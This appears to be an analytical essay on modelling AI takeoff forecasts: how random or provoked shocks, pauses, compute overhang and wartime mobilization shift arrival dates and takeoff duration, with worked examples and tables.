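Adding shocks that only delay progress should not make takeoff arrive earlier in any run. To test this, the modeller has to compare each run's arrival date with and without shocks. This comparison reveals the mistake of drawing a new baseline time after each shock, which the average arrival date across runs can hide.

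The average can also mislead when the code is correct. Suppose the modeller ends the running example at year 40 and drops any run that hasn't arrived by then. All ten baseline runs arrive in time, but shocks delay 9% of runs past year 40. The mean arrival time of the remaining runs is 9.9 years, earlier than the baseline mean of 11.2, even though shocks don't make any run arrive sooner.

Running the code on a case with a known answer also helps. Jayasekara and colleagues tested their formula for the share of useful working time this way, against 250 simulations at each setting. The running example works as a test for a shock simulation, which should give a mean of 13.44 years and an 18.56% chance of arrival by year 2, apart from random error. On a real forecast, the average delay should equal the shock rate multiplied by the lost time and the baseline mean, if the rate is constant and the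 lost time doesn't depend on when a shock strikes.

The number of runs needed depends on which part of the forecast matters. Shocks take only 1.4 percentage points off the chance of arrival by year 2. Two separate simulations of 1,000 runs each, one with shocks and one without, would typically differ by about 1.8 points through random variation alone, which could hide the effect or make it appear reversed. If both simulations use the same 1,000 baseline runs, the random error in the difference falls to about 0.4 points.

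Estimating the right tail takes far more runs. In the example, takeoff arrives after year 60 in about 17 of 10,000 runs, and the random error in a count that small is about a quarter of its size. With 1,000 runs, there would be one or two such late arrivals, or none. The problem is worse in restart models: with the exponential baseline and shocks at 5% a year, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so one extreme run can shift the average noticeably even in a very large simulation. The median and the 90th percentile are much safer to report.

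## How delays change the odds of a fast or slow takeoff

Takeoff runs from an opening milestone to a closing one, so a shock lengthens takeoff only if it delays the closing milestone more than the opening one. A war that stops progress for four years before takeoff begins delays both milestones by four years and doesn't change how long takeoff lasts. If the same war happens halfway through takeoff, it delays only the closing milestone, and takeoff lasts four years longer.

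Shocks before takeoff can also affect its duration indirectly. If a shock slows progress without stopping it, takeoff may begin while the shock is still going on. A freeze in compute growth leaves the developer with fewer chips for takeoff, while a pause that lets unused chips pile up leaves it with more. In the running example, every shock is a full stop with no after-effects, so only shocks between the two milestones affect how long takeoff lasts.

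### Long takeoffs meet more shocks

Long takeoffs, like late arrivals, leave more time for shocks. If the chance of a shock is 5% a year, a shock is about ten times as likely during a six-year takeoff as during a six-month one.

| Takeoff duration without shocks | Share of runs | Chance of at least one shock | Average duration with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 30% | 2.5% | 0.6 years |
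| 2 years | 30% | 9.5% | 2.4 years |
| 6 years | 40% | 25.9% | 7.2 years |

A single shock stretches a half-year takeoff to 4.5 years, so it no longer counts as fast. The chance of a fast takeoff is therefore 30% multiplied by the 97.5% chance of meeting no shock, or 29.3%. Two-year takeoffs that meet no shock add 27.1 percentage points, so the chance of a takeoff under three years falls from 60% to 56.4%. The mean length rises from 3.15 to 3.78 years, and six-year takeoffs account for three-quarters of that increase. The chance of a takeoff lasting ten years or more rises from zero to 10.5%.

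The limit on how far shocks can move early arrival dates also applies to takeoff duration. At a shock rate of 5% a year, shocks could lower Lifland's December 2025 odds of 30% and 60% to no lower than 28.5% and 51.6%, regardless of the exact durations behind those odds.

### When takeoff itself raises the risk

The estimates so far assume that shocks are no more likely during takeoff than in any other year. But a rival government might attack when it sees AI advancing quickly, or a frightened public might demand a halt. If the shock rate rises to 30% a year between the opening and closing milestones, the chance of a fast takeoff falls to 25.8%, and the chance of one under three years falls to 42.3%. The mean length more than doubles, to 6.9 years, because at least one shock hits 45% of the takeoffs that would otherwise last two years and 83% of those that would otherwise last six.

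Small monthly risks can add up to a rate that high. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland describes a problem with writing a scenario one month at a time. If some "super crazy thing" has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely story for every month is that it doesn't happen, so the finished scenario contains too few such events. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have included more of them. The 3% was only an illustration, but at that rate the chance of at least one such event is 31% over one year and 52% over two.

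Even if shocks come at a rate of 30% a year, most fast takeoffs stay fast. Halving the chance of a fast takeoff in the example would require a rate of 139% a year, or about one shock every nine months.

Any stop of two and a half years or more gives the same odds as a four-year stop, because it already pushes a half-year takeoff past the three-year mark. But a half-year takeoff that loses three months still finishes within a year, so three-month stops occurring at a rate of 30% a year leave the chance of a fast takeoff at 29.7%.

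### Reasons to expect war, sabotage or a halt

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think the United States or China might risk nuclear war for the same reason, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the other side's AI were clearly improving itself at an explosive rate. In that case, the danger would arise during takeoff. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

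The precedents are mixed. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Fear of a rival's rise can therefore lead serious people to consider an attack, but neither attack happened, and both rivals went on to build large arsenals.

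The speed of takeoff may affect how tempted a country that is behind in AI is to attack the leader's programme. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares two cases in which the weaker country is permanently behind. If AI improves gradually, that country loses by attacking and can tolerate the result of waiting. If AI improves abruptly and soon gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may be worse than a war. A country is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond.

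A government could also halt its own developers. In *AI 2027*, someone quits the leading company and leaks a memo about warning signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one of the two endings, the committee chooses to slow down, but only for a few months because China is close behind. A halt that short would not turn most fast takeoffs into slow ones. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write an ending with a longer slowdown but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic.

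Longer halts probably need an agreement between rivals. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. If takeoff makes those dangers obvious, it could also make a long halt more likely.

The AI Futures Project has run more than thirty tabletop exercises in which players act out a takeoff. Each begins just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. According to the project's *About Us* page, every exercise includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war. If "a few" means three, roughly one exercise in ten escalates to world war.

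These exercises are weak evidence of how often real takeoffs would provoke a war. They last four hours, and the players already know that the exercise is about AI and that AI is about to become extremely powerful, which real leaders may not believe. Most exercises still end with superintelligence, so many of the attacks in them don't stop progress permanently. A cyberattack that delays the leading company by three weeks counts as an event in an exercise, but it barely counts as a delaying shock in a simulation.

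### Reasons to expect little interference

Leaders have no reason to fight over an intelligence explosion if they don't believe in one, and Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks as harmless as running computers, and they doubt that an attack would reliably destroy the rival's programme. In some of the tabletop exercises, governments are "asleep at the wheel" and the leading company ends up with the power.

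The risk of war depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on the true state of the technology. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. According to the newsletter Import AI, they find that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Import AI (2025) adds that advisers who succeed in explaining powerful AI to a government may therefore make war more likely.

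Burdette and Demelash also think a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival from getting one. In a war to preserve a monopoly, the leader would attack a country that is behind. This would delay the follower but not the frontier, unless the follower struck back at the leader's data centres or chip supply. Counting every war during takeoff as a delay to takeoff would therefore overstate the effect.

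It isn't clear how much a rival would see. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a project to build superintelligence would probably be too large to keep secret. It adds that a rival may not attack if it believes it can still win the race, which is plausible when the gap is a few months. A rival could spot a new data centre by satellite, but if takeoff comes mainly from better algorithms running on existing chips, there may be little new to see from outside until it is nearly over.

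Countries' ability to see one another's AI projects could also slow progress without any attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which countries hold back because each threatens to sabotage the others, and notes that this standoff is stable only while the projects stay visible. A simulation should represent the standoff as slower progress throughout takeoff, and add a shock only if a country carries out its threat.

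Governments might reduce the risk deliberately. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues for mutual restraint and assurance instead of threats of preventive attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive advantage against its adversaries. It finds that such a promise would work best while adversaries are still unsure what the United States would do, and would be hard to make believable once they were very confident that it would use the advantage against them. If that is right, restraint has to begin before takeoff, even though the need for it is least obvious then.

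Even a government that wants to act needs time. In one exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, players acted as senior American security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that to shape an international response, they needed to establish who was responsible for the attack. In a six-month takeoff, a few months spent on that question could take up most of the time available.

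### Risk per year or risk per takeoff

The disagreement about provoked shocks is partly about whether danger grows with time or with progress. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by separate authors, includes both views. Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes from a long period in which states can't tell how advanced their rivals are, so a quick and fairly transparent advance would be safer. Miles Brundage argues that rapid progress itself causes crises, because companies cut corners and governments can't keep up.

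Kreps's view fits a yearly shock rate, under which a quick takeoff avoids most of the risk. On Brundage's view, a quick takeoff causes the same upheaval in less time. Since every takeoff covers the same distance between the opening and closing milestones, a modeller could give each one the same chance of a shock, regardless of its length. The table compares these assumptions in the running example and adds a case in which nobody reacts for the first six months.

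| Shocks during takeoff, each lasting four years | Under one year | Under three years | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 60% | 3.15 years |
| 5% a year | 29.3% | 56.4% | 3.78 years |
| 30% a year | 25.8% | 42.3% | 6.93 years |
| 30% a year, starting after six months | 30% | 49.1% | 6.33 years |
| One shock in 30% of takeoffs, whatever their length | 21% | 42% | 4.35 years |

The third and fifth rows give almost the same chance of a takeoff under three years, but their chances of a fast takeoff differ by nearly five percentage points and their means differ by more than two and a half years. For someone who mainly cares about fast takeoffs, the choice between risk per year and risk per takeoff matters more than the choice between a 5% and a 30% yearly rate.

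A modeller can use different assumptions for different shocks. A political halt in response to a capability milestone can be modelled as a single chance per takeoff, while wars that start through miscalculation fit a yearly rate because every extra month brings more chances for a mistake. A yearly rate of 30% for war alone would be hard to reconcile with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that the absolute probability is low. It is more defensible as a combined rate for war, sabotage and long political halts, though still on the high side.

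### Calendar duration and active progress

Suppose AI needs one year of research to go from the opening milestone to the closing one, and a treaty halts all research for four years when AI is halfway there. Takeoff then lasts five calendar years, longer than in most baseline runs of the example. But each half of the progress still takes only six months, so anyone who has to cope with the change faces the same abrupt jumps as they would without the treaty, separated by four years.

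If progress runs at an even pace, a single halt always leaves at least half of a fast takeoff uninterrupted, because at least half lies on one side of the halt. In practice, progress may well accelerate, and progress after a late halt could then be faster than any before it.

The four-year gap may still be very valuable, because researchers could spend it studying AI that is halfway to superintelligence, and governments could negotiate. The developers in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* get only a few months, and they can't be confident that their safety work has succeeded. Whether the interrupted takeoff counts as fast depends on what the forecast is for. A legislature that wants to know how many sessions it will have to pass a law needs the calendar duration, including the gap. An emergency agency needs to know how fast AI advances while research is running, so that it can estimate how much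 could change during a three-month response.

A forecast should therefore report both the calendar duration of takeoff and the time spent in active progress, which is the calendar duration minus any time when progress has stopped. In the running example, shocks never change the time spent in active progress. Its mean stays at 3.15 years, and the chance that it is under a year stays at 30%.

| Kind of takeoff | Shocks at 5% a year | Shocks at 30% a year |
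|---|---|---|
| Under a year by both measures | 29.3% | 25.8% |
| Under a year of active progress, but longer by the calendar | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Over a year by both measures | 70% | 70% |

A single figure doesn't show the middle row. Two forecasters who agree completely about the technology could give 30% and 25.8% for a fast takeoff only because they disagree about war, and then mistakenly argue about software research.

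Unlike delays that stop progress, chip shortages and compute cuts only slow it. AI still changes during them, but more gradually and over a longer period, so that time counts as active progress. Time that developers spend retraining models also counts, because retraining is an ordinary part of the work. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* included retraining in the AI Futures Model for the first time, which made very fast takeoffs less likely and lengthened takeoff somewhat.

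Published forecasts don't all measure takeoff duration the same way. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts leave out all interruptions, so their durations are close to the time spent in active progress. Its November forecasts could in principle include time lost to a war. Reading either set as a forecast of calendar time overstates the chance of a fast takeoff, by an amount that depends on the shocks left out.

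### Early arrival and fast takeoff

In the AI Futures Model, takeoff tends to be faster when it arrives earlier, but the running example leaves out this link. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* measures the link by the share of runs in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research take at most about 70% as long as the one before. That share is 17% across all runs, but 35% among runs that reach a superhuman coder (a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder) in 2027.

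The modellers assumed, reasonably, that if AI improves quickly at coding, it also tends to improve quickly at research taste, so the link is partly an input to the model rather than a finding.

To show how shocks affect such a link, suppose that earlier takeoffs in the running example tend to be faster. The five earliest runs, due in years 1 to 5, have a 50% chance of a half-year takeoff, a 30% chance of a two-year one and a 20% chance of a six-year one. For the five later runs, the chances are 10%, 30% and 60%. Averaged over all ten runs, the odds are the same as before. Without shocks, takeoffs that begin by year 5 are fast 50% of the time, and later ones are fast 10% of the time.

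Random shocks at 5% a year, before and during takeoff, narrow this difference between early and late arrivals from 40 percentage points to about 35. The shocks delay some early runs past year 5, and these runs are more likely to have a fast takeoff than the other late arrivals. With shocks, the chance of a fast takeoff is 48.8% for arrivals by year 5 and 14.2% for later ones.

Shocks slightly strengthen the link between later arrival and longer takeoff when takeoff length is measured in years. Without shocks, the average takeoff lasts 2.05 years in the early runs and 4.25 in the later ones, a difference of 2.2 years. With shocks, the averages are 2.46 years for arrivals by year 5 and 4.80 for later arrivals, a difference of 2.34. Late arrivals still have longer takeoffs on average, and more shocks occur during long takeoffs. If the shock rate rises to 30% a year during takeoff, the difference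 grows to 4.3 years.

A four-year halt that began today would delay every run equally, so it would not change the link between later arrival and slower takeoff. A lasting freeze in compute growth would strengthen that link because it would delay arrival and slow takeoff in the same runs.

Some futures may also be more prone to shocks than others, both before and during takeoff. Suppose half the runs in the original example, where arrival and duration are unrelated, have no shocks and the other half have them at a rate of 10% a year. A late arrival is then a sign of a shock-prone future, in which more shocks will probably occur during takeoff too. But the effect is small. The chance of a takeoff lasting under three years is 56.9% for arrivals by year 10 and 55.9% for later ones.

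Reweighting a model's runs to account for delaying shocks can falsely lower the chance of a fast takeoff. Halstead reweighted the finished runs of the AI Futures Model to match his own forecast of when the automated coder would arrive. That is sensible if the model is wrong about how hard the technology is, because a run with slower research should also have a slower takeoff. But a shock such as a war, if it comes before takeoff, doesn't affect the research that follows. In the linked example, shocks reduce the chance of arrival by year 5 from 50% to 43.6%. Giving later runs more weight until the arrival dates match would lower the chance of a fast takeoff to 27.4%, when the correct figure is 29.3%. To represent a shock, the modeller should move the dates within each run and leave the weights unchanged.

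People watching real events can make a similar mistake. Suppose takeoff begins in year 7 of the linked example. Either progress was slow and took all seven years, or it took only three and a shock halted it for the other four. If observers know only the date, they should put the chance of a takeoff with under a year of active progress at 16%. That chance rises to 50% if they also know there was a four-year halt, and falls to 10% if they know there wasn't. A halt that long would be hard to miss, so observers can subtract it from the wait before drawing conclusions about takeoff. Partial slowdowns are harder to subtract, because nobody can see how quickly AI would have advanced without them.

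## When a pause before takeoff makes the takeoff itself shorter

Subtracting the length of a pause from the wait for takeoff works only if AI progress resumes where it stopped. If a government bans large training runs while chip factories keep working, developers will have many more chips when the ban ends than when it began, and can soon train a much larger model. This accumulated computing power is called a compute overhang. The chips don't have to sit idle during the ban, since a company could use them to serve customers and switch them to training afterwards.

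### A two-year pause in Davidson's older figures

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give figures that let us work out the effect by hand. The median gap between his opening and closing milestones is 3.5 factors of ten of effective compute, slightly less than the four in his report. Effective compute grows by 1.3 factors of ten a year, with 0.8 from better algorithms and 0.5 from hardware (0.3 from higher spending and 0.2 from cheaper compute). Takeoff therefore lasts 3.5 ÷ 1.3 = 2.7 years.

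Suppose a two-year pause on all training and algorithm work begins just before AI reaches the opening milestone. Hardware keeps growing by 0.5 factors of ten a year, so one factor of ten accumulates during the pause. When the pause ends, developers use the accumulated chips, pass the opening milestone and are already one factor of ten into the gap. The other 2.5 factors take 1.9 years. Takeoff starts two years late but ends only 1.2 years late.

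For a pause just before takeoff, the general formula is

takeoff duration = (gap − hardware growth per year × length of pause) ÷ speed

Each year of pause shortens takeoff by about 0.4 years, so this takeoff would need a pause of 4.4 years to last less than a year.

The effect depends on when the pause begins.

| Start of the two-year pause | Delay to opening milestone | Takeoff duration | Delay to closing milestone |
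|---|---|---|---|
| One factor of ten or more before takeoff | 1.2 years | 2.7 years | 1.2 years |
| Half a factor of ten before takeoff | 1.6 years | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |
| Just before takeoff | 2 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| Halfway through takeoff | none | 3.9 years | 1.2 years |

After an early pause, developers use up the stored compute before takeoff begins, so takeoff keeps its normal length. A pause halfway through takeoff lengthens it in calendar time but cuts the time spent in active progress to 1.9 years.

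### Which inputs keep growing

A chip-supply shock builds up no stock of chips for later use, because nobody makes the missing chips. If the supply stops for the first two years of takeoff, only algorithms improve, and AI advances by 1.6 factors of ten in those two years instead of 2.6. The remaining 1.9 take another year and a half after supply resumes, so takeoff lasts 3.5 years instead of 2.7. This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that research on algorithms keeps its full pace without new chips for experiments.

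To tell whether a shock will shorten or lengthen takeoff, a modeller can therefore ask which inputs keep growing while it lasts.

| Shock | Chips | Money for AI | Algorithms | Arrival | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training halt | Keep growing | Keeps growing at first | Stop or slow down | Later | Shorter if the halt ends just before takeoff |
| Chip cutoff | Stop growing | Available, but with little to buy | Improve more slowly | Later | Longer if the cutoff lasts into takeoff |
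| Financial crash | Grow more slowly, after a lag | Falls | Improve more slowly | Later | Longer if the slump lasts into takeoff |
| Broad international agreement that also covers chips | Stop or grow slowly | Falls | Stop or slow down | Later | About the same if the agreement ends before takeoff |

The durations in the table are in calendar time, so any of these shocks can lengthen a takeoff that has already begun. A crash can also leave a small overhang, because chip designs keep improving during the slump and returning investors can buy better chips for the same money.

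A training halt that doesn't stop work on algorithms stores algorithmic progress as well as hardware. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor and prevent than access to compute. If algorithms improve during the two-year pause at 0.4 factors of ten a year, the rate Davidson's slides give for the previous decade, the pause stores 1.8 factors of ten in total. Takeoff then lasts 1.3 years and ends only about seven months late.

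### Two arguments that delay makes takeoff faster

A 2023 forum post, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, which adds the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency to get a level of capability. Each of the three has a fixed pool of improvement left, and an explosive takeoff starts when the total reaches a set threshold. If developers reach that threshold with less software progress, they must have used more investment and better hardware, and more of the software pool remains. Software has the largest pool, and AI researchers can use it up fastest, so takeoff then reaches a higher speed.

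Bigger training runs add to the effect because the supercomputer that trained a model can immediately run many copies of it. In the post's arithmetic, a hundred times the investment gives ten times as many AI researchers, but with diminishing returns they produce about three times as much research.

The post's numbers come from modeling faster investment rather than a pause. Using up the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff raises the peak speed from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten a year. With the extra AI researchers included, the peak rises from 24 to 52. The post argues that a pause would have a similar effect if it mainly slowed software. But several constants in the model are arbitrary, including a hundredfold jump in the pace of improvement when takeoff starts, and the post describes the speeds as illustrative. Peak speed also doesn't measure how long takeoff lasts. The model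 gives forecasters a reason to expect a pause on software to speed up takeoff, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

One commenter objected that the pool of money developers could move into training isn't fixed but doubles every couple of years as the world spends more on AI chips. Waiting therefore makes the pool larger, which suggests that the model understates the case for spending early. Another commenter pointed out that technical limits set the speed of takeoff only when nobody controls it. If a pause gave governments time to gain control, they could choose a far slower takeoff than the chips allowed.

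In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo suspects that late takeoffs could be very fast, partly because compute would have accumulated and partly because the first methods to reach the milestones would probably use it inefficiently. Developers could then improve those methods quickly, and each improvement would let the existing chips do more.

The argument applies to any delay during which chips accumulate, not only to a pause. If a war delays takeoff by cutting off the chip supply, there is no stockpile of compute to speed up takeoff when it comes. The argument is also consistent with the link between early arrival and fast takeoff in the AI Futures Model. That link compares futures in which the technology is easier or harder to build, whereas a pause changes the date without changing the difficulty, so a simulation can include both effects.

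### How much of the stored compute is usable

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* discusses whether a developer that stops doing bigger training runs for a while would later catch up to where it would have been, or just resume growing at the old rate. It concludes that the answer is somewhere in between, but doesn't specify where.

Investors who feared that a pause would become permanent might stop funding data centres and the chips in them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI build-out as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, with roughly 40% of the stock market tied to it. But chips would keep arriving after funding stopped, because large projects take years to finish. Epoch AI gives lead times of about two years for a large site in Abilene, Texas, and four to five years for Meta's Hyperion. During a short pause,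 companies would therefore accumulate mostly chips they had already ordered, unless they cancelled the orders. A loss of funding seems more likely to limit the overhang from a long pause.

Hardware also ages, though this matters little while the stock of chips grows quickly. According to an older estimate from Epoch AI, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019. At that rate it would grow 5.3-fold during a two-year pause, so developers could scrap every chip from before the pause and still have 81% of their compute. Ageing would reduce the stock much more under an agreement that also stopped chip production.

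The worked example never gives back the algorithmic progress lost during the pause, so it already allows for the objection that unused chips don't replace experiments. But it leaves out how much ten times as many chips would speed up later research. By the AI Futures Project's survey figure, algorithms would at first improve about 2.5 times as fast as normal. The boost would fade as developers caught up on the easier ideas they had missed. If hardware growth normally just offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, takeoff would last about 1.2 years, compared with 1.9 in the simple example.

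| Two-year pause just before takeoff | Compute stored, in factors of ten | Takeoff duration | Delay to closing milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can use all the stored chips | 1.0 | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| They can use them, and the chips also speed up research | 1.0 | 1.2 years | 0.6 years |
| They catch up only halfway | 0.5 | 2.3 years | 1.6 years |
| Spending stops growing, but compute still gets cheaper | 0.4 | 2.4 years | 1.7 years |
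| An agreement freezes chips too | 0 | 2.7 years | 2 years |

However strong the catch-up, a pause can't make takeoff end earlier unless it leads to more chips or better algorithms than there would have been without it. With a simple pause, developers on any given date have no more hardware and no better algorithms than they would have had otherwise. A simulation in which a simple pause makes superintelligence arrive earlier probably has a mistake.

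Some steps also take a fixed time no matter how many chips a company has. A training run takes weeks or months, and some experiments can't start until others have finished. Halstead's minimum takeoff length is one simple way to represent this limit.

There is little historical evidence for a large jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* answers "No." Land speed records were the closest example, but the faster progress didn't last, and few people put much effort into the technology. The American navy between the world wars may have shown something similar, though the other great powers' navies did not. These cases are weak evidence about AI, since it is hard to think of another technology that governments halted while its most important input kept growing severalfold a year.

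### Random halts and provoked halts

In the running example, no progress accumulates during a shock. Suppose instead that chips keep piling up during each halt, and that hardware supplies 38% of progress, as in Davidson's figures (0.5 ÷ 1.3). A four-year halt then builds up enough hardware to replace about a year and a half of normal progress. If the halt ends just before takeoff, a two-year takeoff shrinks to under six months and a six-year one to four and a half years. The chance of a fast takeoff rises from 30% to 60%.

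A random halt can turn a two-year takeoff into a fast one only if it begins within about the last six months of progress before takeoff. At a rate of 5% a year, the chance of that is under 3%, so even if every shock were a halt of this kind, shocks would add only about 0.8 percentage points to the chance of a fast takeoff.

Halts that governments impose because AI is about to take off matter much more. If 30% of runs have a four-year halt just before the opening milestone, the chance of a fast takeoff rises from 30% to 39%. If the same halts come during takeoff, the chance falls to 21%, measured in calendar time. A forecaster who expects a political halt therefore needs to decide whether it will come before or after the opening milestone, and the answer may depend on little more than how the forecaster defines that milestone.

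### Overhang in the 2026 proposals

Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down. Several proposals for a slowdown differ on whether to let chips accumulate.

Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, has the largest overhang. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to hold back software and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, while the world keeps building data centres. The extra compute is meant to let developers run large models whose reasoning people can read, instead of getting the same ability from smaller models that are harder to understand.

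*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, works out what would happen if the deal collapsed. Compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have lasted a year would therefore be 25 times as fast and take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast and take perhaps a single day. Davidson has raised the same worry, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

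Those durations are probably too short. They come from extending an estimate for one factor of ten to two and then four factors of ten, and a developer can't finish a month-long training run in a day. But the direction of the effect seems right, and it could be largest in a future where a lack of chips would have kept takeoff slow, because the stored chips could make it fast.

Plan A's answer is for each country to put its data centres where the other can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that either side could detect a violation and respond within days, or would choose to respond. If China destroyed the American data centres, it would lose its own in return, and the United States might already have copied its improved models elsewhere. In a simulation, a collapse of the deal followed by destruction would remove existing compute and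 slow takeoff, while a collapse without destruction would release the overhang. The modeller needs a probability for each outcome, as well as for the deal itself. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the people behind Plan A give a 5–20% chance of something like it happening.

Forethought leans towards the reverse plan of banning the construction of new chips and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. Governments could build more chips later if that turned out to be safer, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable ones. The drawback is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. A commenter on *AI 2040* thought that heavy limits on compute alone might add 15 to 30 years in many futures, and the AI Futures Project replied that this version was competitive with its own. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*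 suggests a simpler agreement with China to limit the gigawatts of new data centres. That would shrink the overhang but not remove it, because companies could still put more efficient chips in existing data centres.

Proposals for the United States alone mostly try to avoid a full stop. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position, and prefers "pacing", which means choosing how fast development goes. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research. New chips would keep arriving because customers would still be paying for them, so the reply about lost revenue mostly wouldn't apply.

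Such a cap also stores compute in a second way. If a government imposed and later lifted the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose, a company's research compute could more than quadruple without any new chips. The AI Futures Project considers the overhang a smaller problem for domestic pacing than for an international deal, because the United States could slow down for only about a year before China caught up.

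Holding compute in reserve can also be an advantage. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and argues that the United States could therefore slow its research and speed up again if China came close. But if it did speed up, the compute it had held back would make the rest of takeoff faster.

Whoever ends a pause also decides how quickly to use the compute stored during it. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. If the talks fail, he wants development to resume as slowly as possible without the United States losing to China. A modeller could represent this by releasing the stored compute gradually, and use a sudden jump only for runs in which the pause ends in a race.

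## When war or rivalry speeds AI up

A government that fears losing a race could also mobilize, redirecting money, people and industry to try to make AI advance faster than it would have without any pause. It could pool rival companies' chips in one project, buy more chips than investors would pay for, waive the permits that delay power plants and data centres, or direct engineers and electricians to AI projects.

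Governments mobilize most readily in wartime, so a war could first stop AI progress and then speed it up. Whether the war hastens or delays takeoff overall depends mainly on how far away takeoff was when the war began.

### How much time mobilization saves

Suppose a run has R years of progress left at normal speed, and mobilization makes progress a times as fast after a start-up lag. Progress continues at its normal pace during the lag, so R − lag years' worth remains when the speed-up begins. The developer gets through that in (R − lag) ÷ a years. The difference is the time saved:

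time saved = (R − lag) × (1 − 1/a)

A speed-up brings takeoff forward only in runs where takeoff is further away than the lag before the speed-up begins. If progress doubles in speed after a two-year lag, a run that was eight years from takeoff gets there in five. A run that was 18 months from takeoff is unaffected, because it gets there before the lag ends.

If every run in the running example got this speed-up, the mean arrival time would fall from 11.2 years to about 6.6. The chance of arrival by year 2 would stay at 20%, and the chance by year 5 would rise only from 50% to 60%. Like random shocks, mobilization changes the latest arrival dates far more than the earliest ones.

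The speed-up factor, a, is harder to estimate than the lag. A state that doubles the growth of computing hardware doesn't necessarily double the speed of AI progress, because much of it comes from better algorithms. In Davidson's older figures, AI gains 1.3 factors of ten each year, of which hardware contributes 0.5. Doubling the hardware part raises the total to 1.8, so a is about 1.4. It would be somewhat higher if the extra chips also sped up research on algorithms. In the compute-only model of Whitfill and colleagues, a would eventually reach 2.

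Pooling chips doesn't fit the rule, because it raises compute once without changing its growth rate. A project that starts with extra compute equal to a year's growth stays about a year ahead, whether the milestone is five years away or thirty. A modeller should subtract a fixed amount of time for pooling and use the rule only for sustained increases in the rate of progress.

### How long the lag might be

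Epoch AI estimates peacetime lead times for expanding compute. The last two columns of the table apply the mobilization rule to those lead times, on the generous assumption that each step alone would double the speed of AI progress once finished.

| Step | Lead time | Time saved, run 3 years away | Time saved, run 8 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About half a year | 1.3 years | 3.8 years |
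| Building a data centre | 1–2 years | 0.5–1 year | 3–3.5 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years | 0–0.5 years | 2.5–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years | 0.5 years | 3 years |
| Building a leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years | None | 1.5–2 years |

Buying chips is the quickest step a government can take to speed up AI, but it can do this within months only if the chips have already been made. If the factories are already at full capacity, the government mostly takes chips away from other buyers.

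Political will could shorten some of these lead times. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a year or two is more usual. But xAI did this as a private company without any mobilization, so a state might speed up construction by less than the usual lead times imply.

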